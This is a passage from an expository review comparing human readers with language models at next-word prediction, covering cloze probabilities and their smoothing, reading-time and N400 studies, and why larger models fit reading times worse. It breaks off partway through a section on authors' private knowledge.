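The published averages are 13% for content words, 30% for function words and 22% overall. These seem to weight each word class equally, although there are six times as many nouns as pronouns. Weighting by the number of words in each class gives 15% for content words, 31% for function words and 21% overall. The most common answer matched the actual word for 23% of content words, 41% of function words and 30% of all words.

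The average reader's top-1 accuracy on these passages was therefore about 21%, and a vote among 40 readers was right about 30% of the time. In the podcast experiment, the figures were 28% and 37%, so voting added about 9 points in both. The Provo readers probably scored lower because they had seen only 25 words on average, while the podcast participants had heard the whole story up to that point. Luke and Christianson found that words became easier to guess later in a sentence and later in a passage. Their students also had no incentive to try hard, since their course credit didn't depend on accuracy.

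Only 5% of content words and 19% of function words were guessed correctly by more than two thirds of readers. Psychology experiments on prediction often use sentences that nearly everyone completes with the same word, but such sentences are unusual in ordinary prose.

Wrong answers were often close, though. One passage began "With schools still closed, cars still buried and streets still", and the next word was "blocked". Only 7% of readers gave it, but 79% gave a verb, and the two most common answers were "closed" and "covered". Across the passages, when the next word was a noun or a verb, readers gave a word of the same class 72% of the time. Top-1 accuracy scores a close answer the same as any other wrong answer, but log loss would be lower for a reader who expected a verb with roughly the right meaning, because that reader would have put more probability on "blocked".

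Luke and Christianson found signs of such partial expectations when they tracked the eyes of 84 other people reading the same passages. A word's cloze probability affected how people read it even when another word was the most common answer, and people didn't slow down when the text contradicted the most common answer. This suggests that readers spread their expectations over many words, and a single typed answer captures little of that.

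### Why forty answers cannot give a log loss

The first problem with averaging the surprisal of cloze probabilities to get a human log loss is that many words are not guessed by any participant. These words have a cloze probability of zero, and a single one makes the log loss of the whole text infinite.

Researchers avoid this by smoothing, which means giving a little probability to words that nobody gave. In *Clozing the Gap*, Nair and Oh use the formula

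$$\hat P(w)=\frac{c(w)+1}{N+V}$$

where $c(w)$ is the number of people who gave the word, $N$ is the total number of answers and $V$ is a constant. They tried values of $V$ from 50 to 2,000 and settled on 200. With 40 answers, the formula gives these surprisals in bits:

| People who gave the word | No smoothing | $V=50$ | $V=200$ | $V=2{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 6.5 | 7.9 | 11.0 |
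| 1 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| 40 | 0 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 5.6 |

With $V=200$, the surprisal of a word that a quarter of readers gave rises from 2 bits to 4.4, and a word that every reader gave gets 2.5 bits instead of 0. A model with exactly the same probabilities as the readers would score 2 bits on the first word, so the comparison would wrongly show the readers doing 2.4 bits worse. The formula can also understate readers' surprisal, because it assigns 7.9 bits to every word that nobody gave, whether the word was mildly surprising or almost impossible.

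The effect on perplexity is easy to work out. If every word has $N$ answers, averaging the surprisals over a text of $n$ words gives

$$L=\log_2(N+V)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log_2\big(c(x_t)+1\big)$$

The second term depends only on people's answers, so perplexity, which is $2^L$, is proportional to $N+V$. With 40 answers per word, raising $V$ from 50 to 2,000 multiplies human perplexity by 2,040/90, or about 23, whatever the text and answers. A text made up of the five words in the table would have a human perplexity of 13, 33 or 285, depending on the column.

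The choice of $V$ hardly matters for predicting how long people spend reading each word, which was Nair and Oh's purpose. Changing $V$ adds the same amount to every surprisal, and a regression absorbs the shift. Their fits barely changed over the whole range of $V$. So $V=200$ is a reasonable choice for studying reading times, but that doesn't make it right for measuring people's log loss.

The smoothed values are not proper probabilities either, because they add up to one only if exactly $V$ different words are possible. Over a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the values for $V=200$ add up to about 83. Setting $V$ to 20,000 would make them add up to one, but a word that all 40 readers gave would then have a probability of 0.2%, or a surprisal of 8.9 bits.

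Sampling error also makes estimates for common answers imprecise. If 10 of 40 readers gave a word, the share in a much larger group could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 40%, which is a surprisal of 2.8 to 1.3 bits. Larger groups reduce this error, but they help only slowly with rare words. The *Munich Sentence (MuSe) Database* (2026) contains answers for 619 German sentences from up to 232 participants, so the smallest nonzero share it can record is about 0.4%, or 7.9 bits. Log loss on ordinary text depends heavily on words less probable than that.

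A researcher could at least measure the distortion by sampling 40 words from a model's probabilities in each context and scoring them with the smoothing formula. This would give the log loss the model would appear to have on a cloze test. The difference between that and its true log loss would be the method's error for a predictor of that quality. Mahoney used his compression program to check Shannon's bounds in a similar way.

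### Testing the probabilities on reading times

Nair and Oh drew such samples from a model to explain why model probabilities predict reading times better than cloze probabilities do. People read predictable words faster, so the probabilities that better predict reading times are arguably closer to what readers expect. This comparison doesn't directly measure accuracy at predicting the next word.

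Nair and Oh used GPT-2 small and three collections of reading data: the Provo passages, sentences from amateur novels, and sentences written so that the same word was very predictable, fairly predictable or unpredictable. In the third collection, people guessed the word 91% of the time in contexts like "Her vision is terrible and she has to wear", and 1% of the time in contexts like "Her mother was adamant that she has to wear". The word in both examples is "glasses". The data came from eye tracking and self-paced reading, in which people press a key to see each word, and included six measures of reading time.

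For each measure, Nair and Oh started with a regression that included word length, frequency and position. They then added cloze surprisal, GPT-2 surprisal, or both, and tested how well each version predicted held-out data. On the four eye-tracking measures, adding GPT-2 surprisal to a regression with cloze surprisal improved the predictions, but adding cloze surprisal to one with GPT-2 surprisal did not. On the two self-paced measures, there was no significant difference, and neither kind of surprisal predicted reading times very well.

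They then handicapped GPT-2 in three ways, each of which removed an advantage it might have over a cloze test.

Nair and Oh first handicapped GPT-2 by reducing the resolution of its probabilities to match the cloze data. In each context, they sampled as many words from GPT-2 as there had been human answers, counted them, and applied the same smoothing. This gave GPT-2's probabilities the same coarse steps and the same zeros.

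The second concerned meaning. GPT-2 gives "couch" and "sofa" separate probabilities, but a reader may expect something to sit on without strongly expecting either word. The researchers sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into groups of related tokens (80 groups in the main analysis) and gave each word the total probability of its group.

The third was frequency, since people taking a cloze test seldom come up with rare words. Nair and Oh set the probability of every token below a certain frequency to zero, scaled up the others to compensate, and then smoothed the result.

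All three changes made GPT-2's surprisal a significantly worse predictor of reading times. The decline was clearest on the Provo data, where cloze surprisal added information that the altered versions lacked. GPT-2 no longer had an advantage over cloze surprisal when their resolution was matched. Nair and Oh conclude that a cloze test with many more participants might predict reading times better than existing ones.

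The resolution result matters most for comparing people with models, because it means that much of the weakness of cloze data comes from having 40 answers instead of 50,000 probabilities, not from flaws in readers' expectations. The other two results are harder to interpret. They show that GPT-2's distinctions between near-synonyms and between rare words help it predict reading times, but people might read "sofa" more slowly than "couch" for reasons unrelated to prediction, such as having seen the word less often. Nair and Oh included word frequency in every regression, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. They also used only one model, which was small.

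### How closely models match readers' answers

The other way to measure how closely a model matches people is to compare its probabilities with their answers. *The human unlikeness of neural language models in next-word prediction* (Jacobs and McCarthy, 2020) made this comparison early on, using three neural models and the Provo answers. The models' predictions corresponded closely to people's answers, but the models gave those answers too little probability, especially content words.

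Later studies mostly use the larger collection in *Completion norms for 3085 English sentence contexts* (Peelle, Miller and colleagues, 2020). At least 100 people gave their best guess for the word that completes each sentence. The sentences are eight to ten words long, and psychologists wrote them for experiments, so there is no original word to measure accuracy against. The data can only show how far people and models agree.

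For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the five most common human answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang, 2024) lists the top predictions of several models. GPT-2's were "bee", "swarm", "hive", "black" and "bad". Those of the open model Pythia-160M were "swarm", "bee", "new", "pest" and the fragment "h", which may be the start of "hive". Across all the sentences, Pythia-160M's top prediction matched people's most common answer only 28% of the time. In the podcast experiment, GPT-2's top prediction matched people's most common answer 49% of the time, but that story included many function words, which are easy for both people and models to predict.

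In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) extended the work to Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The best match was the version of the largest model trained on text with repeated documents removed. Its probabilities had a correlation of 0.49 with the cloze probabilities, which therefore account for about a quarter of the variation in the model's. The model gave an average probability of about 25% to words that 75% of people had given. Its probabilities were closer to the cloze probabilities for words that almost nobody or almost everybody gave.

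Other models do no better. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) used the same sentences and found a correlation of 0.45 between cloze probabilities and Pythia-160M's probabilities. The correlation between Pythia and GPT-2 was 0.92, so the two models' predictions resemble each other far more than they resemble people's. Agreement with people was weaker for words that few people had given, perhaps partly because a word's share is mostly noise when only one or two people in a hundred give it.

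### Reasons for the gap between 75% and 25%

Calibration measures how well a model's probabilities match how often the predicted words occur. Jacobs and Grobol call the gap miscalibration, but the comparison here is with what a hundred people typed. A model could be perfectly calibrated on ordinary text and still give 25% to a word that 75% of people chose. Several features of the comparison would produce a gap like this.

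One difference is that Peelle's participants knew their word would end the sentence, while the models were not given this information. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", a next-token model can sensibly give "new" some probability because the sentence could continue, but a person who typed "new" would have failed the task. The probability given to such continuations leaves less for "hive" and "swarm".

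Jacobs and Grobol partly corrected for this by rescaling the model's probabilities to add up to one over the words people gave for each sentence. They report that the model still gave too little probability to most answers, and perhaps slightly too much to the ones nearly everyone gave. But after rescaling, the model's probabilities and the shares of people who gave each answer have the same total for each sentence, so if the model gives too little to some answers, it must give too much to others. The remaining difference is that the model's probability is concentrated on fewer of the words.

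Grouping words by cloze probability also exaggerates the gap. Suppose people give a word in one sentence a probability of 75% and the model gives it 25%, while the figures are reversed for a word in another sentence. A chart of the words people favored will show the model far too low, and a chart of the words the model favored will show people far too low, although both average 50%. Whenever two sets of numbers correlate only moderately, the items chosen for their high values in one set will have lower values in the other. A fair check would also group the words by the model's probability.

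Jacobs and Grobol used the probability of only the first token of each answer, so "wasp" got the probability of "was", which also covers every other continuation that begins with that token. This favors the model in the comparison by overstating its probabilities for answers of several tokens. About half of the answers were single tokens and were unaffected.

The trend across model sizes is more informative than the gap itself, because these flaws affect all the Pythia models similarly. Larger models matched people's answers better, though the gains shrank as the models grew. To find out why, Jacobs and Grobol compared the models with a simple one based on counts of sequences of up to five words in Wikipedia. The correlation with these counts was 0.57 for the 70-million-parameter model and 0.44 for the 2.8-billion one, while people's answers correlated with them at only 0.18. Larger models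 seem to depend less on which words usually follow each other, which makes them more like people in this respect. Similarity in meaning improved only slightly with size. The overlap between words' nearest neighbors in the models' predictions and in people's answers was 48.7% for the 70-million model and 49.8% for the 2.8-billion one.

This is the opposite of the trend for reading times, which larger models predict less well. The Pythia results stop at 2.8 billion parameters, far below the size of current models, so they can't show whether similarity to people keeps rising, levels off or declines in larger models.

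Developers can also train a model directly to match human predictions. Eisape, Zaslavsky and Levy, in *Cloze Distillation* (2020), fine-tuned an existing language model on human next-word predictions and reported signs that it then predicted reading times better. Such training need not make the model better at predicting text, and could easily make it worse if readers' guesses are less accurate than the model's.

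### Whether the answers are samples from people's beliefs

Everything above treats the share of people who gave a word as the probability readers assign to it. Smith and Levy pointed out that this holds only if everyone has the same probabilities and each person picks an answer at random in proportion to them. Neither condition is obviously true. A cloze test has no time limit, and people can reflect, look for a clever answer, or type the word they think most likely.

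Researchers can't directly observe the probabilities people assign to the next word, so Smith and Levy compared cloze answers with word frequencies in text. They chose 300 four-word sentence beginnings that were common enough in their trillion-word web collection for them to count what came next. They asked 140 students to continue each beginning naturally, and excluded six who admitted using Google. The table shows some of the results.

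| Beginning | Next word | Share on the web | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| He played a key | role | 94% | 42% |
| When she began to | cry | 2.5% | 19% |
| It usually takes the | form | 34% | 1.5% |
| In the winter and | spring | 66% | 40% |
| In the winter and | fall | 2.3% | 19% |
| The time needed to | complete | 41% | 6.7% |

The correlation between the two kinds of probability, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.52 for the web and 0.59 for a collection of 89 billion words from books. Smith and Levy then fitted a formula in which a word's share of the answers depends on properties of the word itself and on its probability in text raised to a power, which they estimated at 0.79. A power of one would mean that answers follow the text, and a lower power makes the shares more even. At 0.79, two words with probabilities of 90% and 10% in text would get 85% and 15% of the answers. Students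 also favored words that were familiar, concrete, or associated with a word they had just read. For example, "fall" is rare after "In the winter and", because people usually write "fall and winter", but "winter" brings it to mind.

These biases could come from the test itself, or readers could have mistaken expectations. To find out which, Smith and Levy measured how long 38 other students took to read sentences that continued 179 of the beginnings in one of two ways. Cloze probability helped predict reading times after they controlled for probability in text, but probability in text didn't help after they controlled for cloze probability. If the biases came only from the test, probability in text should have been the better predictor, so at least some of the errors in people's answers are probably errors in what they expect. The evidence is fairly thin, because the advantage of cloze probability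 was in the same direction but no longer significant when they used the book collection and added more controls.

This seems to conflict with Nair and Oh's finding that a model's probabilities beat cloze probabilities, but differences between the two studies probably explain it. Smith and Levy tested only words that at least one student had given, so no word had a cloze probability of zero. They also had 134 answers for each beginning, while the Provo Corpus has 40. And they compared cloze with a simple count over four words of context, which is a much weaker predictor than GPT-2.

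Smith and Levy's argument implies that a cloze test may understate how accurately readers can predict the next word. Suppose a reader correctly believes that the next word has a 50% chance of being "door", 30% of being "window" and 20% of being "wall". Always answering "door" is right 50% of the time, but choosing among the words at random with those probabilities is right only 38% of the time (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04). If the Provo readers shared the same beliefs and answered at random in this way, the vote of 40 would approximate each reader's best guess, and a typical reader's accuracy would be nearer 30% than 21%. If they all typed their best guess, 21% is the right figure. They were asked for the word they thought would come next, which suggests that they gave their best guesses but doesn't guarantee it. Smith and Levy's own students only had to continue the sentence naturally, so a student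 who wrote something other than "role" after "He played a key" hadn't necessarily made a bad prediction.

If readers give their best guess, cloze shares will be more concentrated than the readers' own probabilities. If every reader thought "hive" had a probability of 30% and each alternative had less, everyone would type "hive", and its cloze probability would be 100%. A model that assigned the same probabilities would give it 30%, and would seem to badly underestimate how often people choose it. This could explain some of the gap between 75% and 25%, because Peelle's participants gave their best guess. We can't tell how much from the answers alone, since each person gave only one word per sentence. A share of 75% could come from a hundred readers who are each 75% sure of a word, or from 75 who are certain of it and 25 who are certain of another.

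More participants would make cloze probabilities more precise and leave fewer zeros to smooth, but the probabilities would still describe a crowd rather than a single reader. The log loss of a crowd's pooled probabilities is never higher than the average log loss of its members. To measure a single reader's log loss, an experimenter would have to collect several answers from the same person in the same context, or ask that person for probabilities directly, as Cover and King did.

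## Why models predict text better than readers

Part of the models' lead comes from how researchers measure people, who struggle to estimate probabilities and to work with tokens. The lead remains after researchers try to correct for this, so models must also have some advantage over readers. Oh and Linzen attribute it to long-term memory of the training text and short-term memory of the passage so far. The guessing games suggest that models also benefit from familiarity with habits of wording that hardly affect what a text means.

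### Facts, names and set phrases

Oh and Linzen's main example is the word "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of". A reader who doesn't know where Presley was born can only expect some American city. If they spread their probability evenly over 256 cities, the surprisal of "Tupelo" is 8 bits, compared with 0.15 bits for a reader or model that gives it 90%. One such word in every hundred would add almost 0.08 bits per word to the reader's log loss.

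Models have had far more chances to pick up facts like this. According to Oh and Linzen, an English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3, a 2024 model from Meta, trained on as many as 15 trillion. At the child's pace, encountering that many words would take 1.8 million years. Models also retain more of their training text. They can sometimes reproduce a passage after a few exposures, whereas people forget most of the wording of a text soon after reading it.

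Models also have an advantage with phrases. Most English speakers can finish "spill the", but a model's training text includes idioms from many more dialects and kinds of writing than any one person encounters. Models can often continue even whole documents, such as the Declaration of Independence, word for word, which most people can't do.

Shlegeris and colleagues found that GPT-Neo and GPT-J were no more accurate on passages from their training data than on held-out ones, so memorizing documents probably adds little to models' accuracy on ordinary web pages. Memorized facts and phrases could still matter a lot, because they recur across thousands of documents, and a model that learned them from one set of pages can use them on pages it has never seen.

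### Exact recall of the earlier text

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that can use every earlier token in their context. For each prediction, a transformer takes weighted averages of its representations of those tokens, a process called attention. The design doesn't inherently make older tokens less accessible, so a model can use a name from 5,000 tokens ago as easily as one from the previous sentence. This improves prediction because a name or concept that has appeared once is much more likely to appear again. In a Russian novel with dozens of characters, a model can retrieve the exact name of a minor character whom most readers have forgotten.

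*Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (Vaidya, Turek and Huth, 2023) compared people with GPT-2 small, adapted to predict whole words, at predicting the next word of repeated text. The text came from five excerpts of roughly 40 to 100 words from transcripts of spoken stories, each shown two to four times in a row. A hundred people saw the words one at a time, for 0.4 seconds each. About every 13 words, the display stopped and showed the previous ten words, and participants had ten seconds to type the next one. They knew that the text would repeat, earned bonuses for good performance, and saw the right answer after each mistake.

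People and GPT-2 were about equally accurate the first time they saw a text. After that, people improved modestly with each repetition, while GPT-2 was almost perfect from the second presentation on. They also stopped finding the same words easy. For one excerpt, the correlation between their accuracies on each word was 0.87 on the first presentation, 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third. Much of this drop is unavoidable, because a model that gets nearly every word right has almost no variation in accuracy to correlate. The difference in accuracy is therefore better evidence than the correlations.

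GPT-2's recall depends partly on components called induction heads. When the current word has occurred before, an induction head makes the word that followed it last time more probable. When a 65-word excerpt repeats, that word is 64 positions back. Vaidya and colleagues weakened this copying by giving one layer a bias toward recent words. They tuned the bias on people's answers for one excerpt and tested it on the other four. With the bias in the sixth of GPT-2's twelve layers, the model's correlation with people rose by about 0.2 on the repeated presentations and fell by about 0.03 on the first.

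The change also raised GPT-2's perplexity on ordinary stories without repeated passages by more than 40%, or about half a bit per word. The same change in the ninth layer raised perplexity by only about 15%, or 0.2 bits per word. These figures are a rough estimate of how much exact recall improves prediction on normal text. They are probably too high, because adding a bias to a finished network also disturbs whatever else that layer does, and a network trained with the bias from the start could have learned to compensate for it.

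Exact recall should matter more as the context grows, and it may be one reason the models' log loss keeps falling over thousands of characters. Readers also gain from a long context, but mostly by remembering what happened rather than the exact words.

### Habits of wording

Readers of a news story need to know that the minister resigned, but few keep track of whether the newspaper puts "on Tuesday" before or after the verb, since it makes no difference to the story. In next-token prediction, such choices count as much as those that change the meaning. A language model gets feedback on all of them in training, and it can also pick up a particular writer's habits from earlier paragraphs.

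Smith and Levy's comparison of students' continuations with web text gives some idea of the cost. After "It usually takes the", the next word on the web is "form" 34% of the time, but only 1.5% of the students wrote it. If a reader's probabilities matched the students' answers, the excess loss at this position would be at least

$$0.34\log_2\frac{0.34}{0.015}+0.66\log_2\frac{0.66}{0.985}\approx1.15\ \text{bits}$$

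The calculation treats all words other than "form" as a single option, which can only understate the loss. For "He played a key", where "role" follows 94% of the time on the web and 42% of the students wrote it, the same calculation gives a loss of 0.9 bits. The students' preference for "a cup of tea" over "a cup of coffee" gives a loss of only about 0.15 bits. These are upper-end examples, because the students were not trying to predict what other people had written. The students knew all of these phrases but lacked an accurate sense of how often people write them.

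This source probably explains much of small models' lead over readers. GPT-Neo-125M predicted 48% of tokens in the Pile correctly, compared with 58% for the much larger GPT-J and 29% for the players in the Redwood game, who saw similar text. GPT-Neo-125M therefore had most of GPT-J's lead over the players, although it can store only a small fraction of the facts that a large model can. Some of this early lead comes from exact recall, which small transformers also have, and some from the players' trouble with word fragments, which the whole-word filter was meant to remove. No experiment has measured the shares separately.

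### Better predictors, worse fits to reading times

Most of the evidence that large models have learned things readers haven't comes from reading times. Researchers add a model's surprisal to a regression that predicts reading times, as in Nair and Oh's study, and measure how much the fit improves. The fit should improve most for a model whose predictions are close to readers' expectations.

*On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models* tested more than two dozen models with different designs and amounts of training data, and found that better predictors generally fitted human reading times better. Around 2022, this relationship reversed for larger transformers, with better predictors fitting reading times worse.

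Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit...*, compared 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used self-paced reading times from 181 people who read ten stories, and eye-tracking data from ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials. In every family and on both data sets, surprisal from each larger model fitted the reading times worse than surprisal from the next smaller one.

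The larger models' surprisals led to predicted reading times that were too short for names, other nouns and adjectives. On these words, the largest models' surprisal was typically more than 2 bits lower than the smallest models', a bigger difference than on the text as a whole. Predicted times for function words such as "could" were too long because the regression fits a single rate of milliseconds per bit to all words. For example, if readers slow down by 50 milliseconds on a name and 15 on "could", and a small model gives these words surprisals of 10 and 3 bits, a rate of 5 milliseconds per bit fits both. A larger model predicts the name better and gives it 5 bits, but still gives "could" 3. The best single rate is then 8.7 milliseconds per bit, which predicts 43 milliseconds for the name and 26 for "could".

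Names may take longer to read for reasons other than surprise. Oh and Schuler cite evidence that "Elvis Presley" takes longer to process than "a singer" because the name brings more associations to mind. That could explain why every model underestimates the time people spend on names. It doesn't easily explain why the error grows with model size, since the names and the readers stay the same.

In their next study, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), Oh and Schuler separated the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of training text. They used eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order. The developers had saved copies of each model during training. For most of the models, the fit to reading times was best after about two billion tokens. At that point,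 the larger models fitted no worse than the smaller ones. By the end of training, each larger model fitted worse than the next smaller one, as in the earlier study.

The figure of two billion is approximate. The developers saved copies after about one, two and four billion tokens, so the true peak could be anywhere between one and four billion. Two billion tokens are about 1.5 billion words, or more than eleven years of nonstop reading at 250 words a minute, so even the best-fitting model was trained on much more text than most people ever read. Oh and Schuler also trained eight smaller models, and below a certain size the fit got worse again because the models predicted too poorly. Participants in both studies read English text, and the researchers caution that other languages may differ.

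### Readers who know the subject

If knowledge explains the reversal, the best model for a reader should be one with the same knowledge as that reader. Škrjanec and Demberg (2026), in *Language models that match reader experience are better predictors of reading times*, tested this with eye-tracking data from 75 German students, 43 in biology and 32 in physics, who had read six textbook passages from each subject. Students spent less time on passages from their own subject, and the difference was especially large for technical terms.

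The researchers took a German version of GPT-2 and trained one copy further on biology articles and another on physics articles. They then tried three ways of choosing which model to use to calculate surprisal for each student's reading. The first row of the table uses the original model for every student. The second uses the model trained on the passage's subject, and the third uses the model trained on the student's own subject, even when the passage is about the other subject. The numbers are improvements in log-likelihood over a regression without surprisal, so higher is better.

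| Model used | First-pass time | Go-past time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| General German model | 77 | 111 | 141 |
| Model trained on the passage's subject | 84 | 115 | 145 |
| Model trained on the student's subject | 86 | 155 | 176 |

First-pass time runs from when the eyes land on a word to when they first leave it. Go-past time also includes any looking back before the eyes move on, and total time includes later returns to the word. The model that matched the student fitted go-past and total times clearly better than the model that matched the passage, even though that second model predicts the passage better. The two models did not differ significantly on first-pass time.

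Comparing physics and biology students gives better evidence than comparing model sizes, because the passages stay the same while the readers' knowledge differs. It isn't strictly an experiment, because the students weren't randomly assigned to their subjects, and the two groups may differ in other ways. But those differences wouldn't easily explain why each group read its own subject faster.

When the researchers retrained all of the model's weights, the fit to go-past and total reading times peaked after roughly 1,000 steps and was declining by step 16,000, while the model's predictions in its subject kept improving. Oh and Linzen take this as a sign that the model had become more of an expert than the students. Škrjanec and Demberg point out that it had also begun to forget general German, and its perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia articles was rising. When the researchers instead left the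 original weights alone and trained small additional layers, the fit peaked later, and for biology it might have kept improving with more training. This suggests that forgetting caused at least part of the decline.

### Other explanations of the reversal

Oh and Linzen call the evidence for their memory explanation observational and preliminary because most of it comes from people reading newspaper articles and stories that were not designed to test memory. In such texts, a name that requires factual knowledge is usually also a rare word, often long, and likely to have associations. Regressions can adjust for only some of these differences.

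They propose experiments that would vary memory directly. To test long-term memory, researchers would time people as they read sentences about real people and places, then ask what they already knew. If the explanation is right, people who knew where Elvis was born should read "Tupelo" quickly, and a large model's surprisal should fit their reading times better than other people's. The same design would work for idioms and famous documents. For short-term memory, people would read texts that require them to recall a list of items or a character's name. The researchers would vary the length of the list, the item's position in it, and the amount of text between the two mentions.

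Evidence on short-term memory is mixed. Several studies that Oh and Linzen cite found that models fitted reading times better when researchers limited the models' access to earlier words. But in *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025), transformers with human-like memory decay fitted reading times worse. That study used reading times for the same stories and editorials as Oh and Schuler's, so different reading material doesn't explain the conflict.

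Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, offer a rival explanation that doesn't depend on what readers know. In their view, reading times mostly reflect simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the previous one. Models learn these statistics early in training and subtler ones later, so their fit to reading times improves and then worsens.

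One explanation is that readers have little time to process each word. They usually look at a word for less than 250 milliseconds, and the eyes need 110 to 150 milliseconds to prepare a movement. The brain's main response to a word's meaning comes 300 to 500 milliseconds after the word appears. So the eyes often have to start moving before the reader has fully worked out how the previous word fits into the sentence.

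To test the idea, Michaelov and Levy counted short word sequences in six text collections, the largest with trillions of tokens, and compared the results with reading times for the Provo passages. Surprisal based on single words or pairs of words correlated best with reading times, and longer sequences did progressively worse. They also tracked three families of language models through training, and found that the models best fitted both the Provo data and the eye movements of 14 people reading a novel when their predictions most resembled the simple counts.

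These results make it harder to treat the reversal as a direct measure of how much more models know than readers. A model could fit reading times worse just because it uses the whole sentence, which readers also do, but too late to affect their eye movements. Both explanations could be true, however. Škrjanec and Demberg found that matching the reader's knowledge made a difference only for the later measures, as expected if quick statistics control the first look at a word and knowledge affects whether the reader goes back. Michaelov and Levy found the same pattern for total time as for first-pass time, which fits this division less well, though most words in their data got only a single look. *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) reports that the best predictor depends on the reading measure, the layer of the model and the language.

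### Sentences that mislead the reader

Garden-path sentences mislead readers about their structure. In "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", most people first take "fed" as something the girl did, and slow down sharply when "remained" shows that someone fed the girl. Language models also give such words a low probability, but a much higher one than readers' slowdown implies. For the three types of garden-path sentence in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, GPT-2 small's surprisal predicted only about 7%, 15% and 19% of the slowdown. Oh and Linzen suggest that models may have enough memory to track several possible structures at once, whereas readers usually commit to one.

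After further training on people's reading times for garden-path sentences, GPT-2 predicted 73% to 83% of the slowdown on other such sentences with different key words. It also fitted reading times for ordinary text better than before, although the further training used only sentences from the garden-path experiment. This is evidence against the idea that a model needs a weaker memory to read like a person, because the retrained GPT-2 still had access to every earlier word.

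But retraining made the model a worse predictor, raising its perplexity on a set of stories from 53 to 80, or about 0.6 bits per token. This supports the broader claim that more human-like expectations are less accurate, but casts doubt on memory as the only cause. It also shows that researchers should be careful about what they infer from a good fit, since training on reading times can produce one. However, the same method captured at most 22% of the extra time that people need for "attacked" in "the reporter that the senator attacked", compared with "the reporter that attacked the senator", and it mostly worsened the fit to ordinary text.

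### Why larger models match cloze answers better

Jacobs and Grobol found that larger Pythia models came closer to people's cloze answers, while Oh and Schuler found that larger Pythia models fit reading times worse. The studies covered many of the same models, so the difference must come from the tasks.

One difference between the cloze studies and the reading studies is the text they used. The cloze sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a", can be completed with ordinary knowledge and are so short that there is little to recall. The reading studies used stories and editorials full of names and repeated references, where a large model's knowledge and recall help it predict words that readers don't expect.

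The scores also emphasize different words. Jacobs and Grobol correlated probabilities, so their result depends mainly on the words that many people gave. Reading-time studies use surprisal, which is sensitive to differences between small probabilities. If a model raises the probability of a name from 0.1% to 1%, the correlation with cloze answers hardly changes, but the name's surprisal falls by 3.3 bits.

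People taking a cloze test also have time to think, so their answers may reflect the meaning of the sentence more than the first quarter of a second of reading does. Brain recordings support this. The N400 is an electrical response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger for less predictable words. *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2026) used the Pythia models to predict N400 responses from nine earlier studies and reading times from four data sets. Up to two billion tokens of training, the fit to reading times improved and the fit to the N400 stayed poor. After that, larger models and models with more training fitted reading times worse but the N400 better.

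Cloze answers don't measure the same thing as reading times or the N400, a brain response to words. *So Cloze yet so Far* (Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen, 2021) found that language models predicted the N400 better than cloze answers did. *Language Models Explain Word Reading Times Better Than Empirical Predictability* (Hofmann, Remus and colleagues, 2022) found the same for reading times, as Nair and Oh later did.

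The N400 results also weaken the argument, based on reading times, that people don't share a large model's expectations even unconsciously. Reading times can't settle this if eye movements mostly reflect simple statistics, and larger models better predict the N400, which responds more to meaning. But a better fit doesn't mean that people predict as accurately as the models. The N400 could follow a large model's surprisal more closely than a small one's and still be strong when people who have never heard where Elvis was born read "Tupelo".

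### Text on which readers still do better

If the models' lead comes from facts, exact recall and habits of wording, it should shrink on text that offers little of these. Stories told aloud are the best example, because they contain few dates, headings or stock formulas and listeners can follow them without special knowledge. In Vaidya and colleagues' experiment, GPT-2 small did no better than people on such stories until the text repeated, and Botch and Finn's participants beat models as strong as Llama 2 on content words. Botch and Finn's test removed much of the advantage models get from names, habits of wording and exact recall, and a current model with the full transcript might well win.

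Oh and Linzen leave open whether people know things that models don't. Much of what people know doesn't come from text. Most learn that bananas are yellow by seeing them, and writers seldom mention it, so a model that learns only from text may give "yellow" too low a probability where a reader would expect it. People predicted words better when they could hear or see the speaker, which a model working from a transcript can't do.

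Readers can also know things that aren't in a model's training data. The German students' reading depended on what they had studied, and someone reading a message from a close friend similarly knows about the friend's job, family and jokes. That reader might predict the message better than a large model that sees only the text. None of these experiments tested this, because their texts were all written for strangers.

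## Whether out-predicting readers means exceeding the author

The statement that language models predict human text better than humans do can mean any of these things:

- A model guesses a text better than a reader does.
- A model guesses a text better than its author would.
- A model has more of the ability that produced the text, such as skill in medicine, mathematics or storytelling.

The letter games, betting games, token games and cloze tests all compared models with readers, so they directly support only the claim about readers. The earlier comparisons that Shlegeris and colleagues review also used readers, and no published study seems to have had authors predict their own writing.

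A study comparing authors with a model at predicting the authors' own text would be hard to design. Testing authors just before they type a word would be trivial because they already know it, while authors who return to a half-forgotten draft a year later are mostly readers. A more interesting test would fall between these cases. For example, people could write a long letter and guess it word by word a month later, while a model guesses the same letter. Any lead they had over the model would show how much their memories and plans help, but not who writes better.

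### The author's private knowledge

Let $C$ be the text so far, $Y$ the next token, and $Z$ the author's private state, meaning the facts, plans and intentions that the author has in mind but hasn't written down. A reader and a model both see only $C$, so their log losses are

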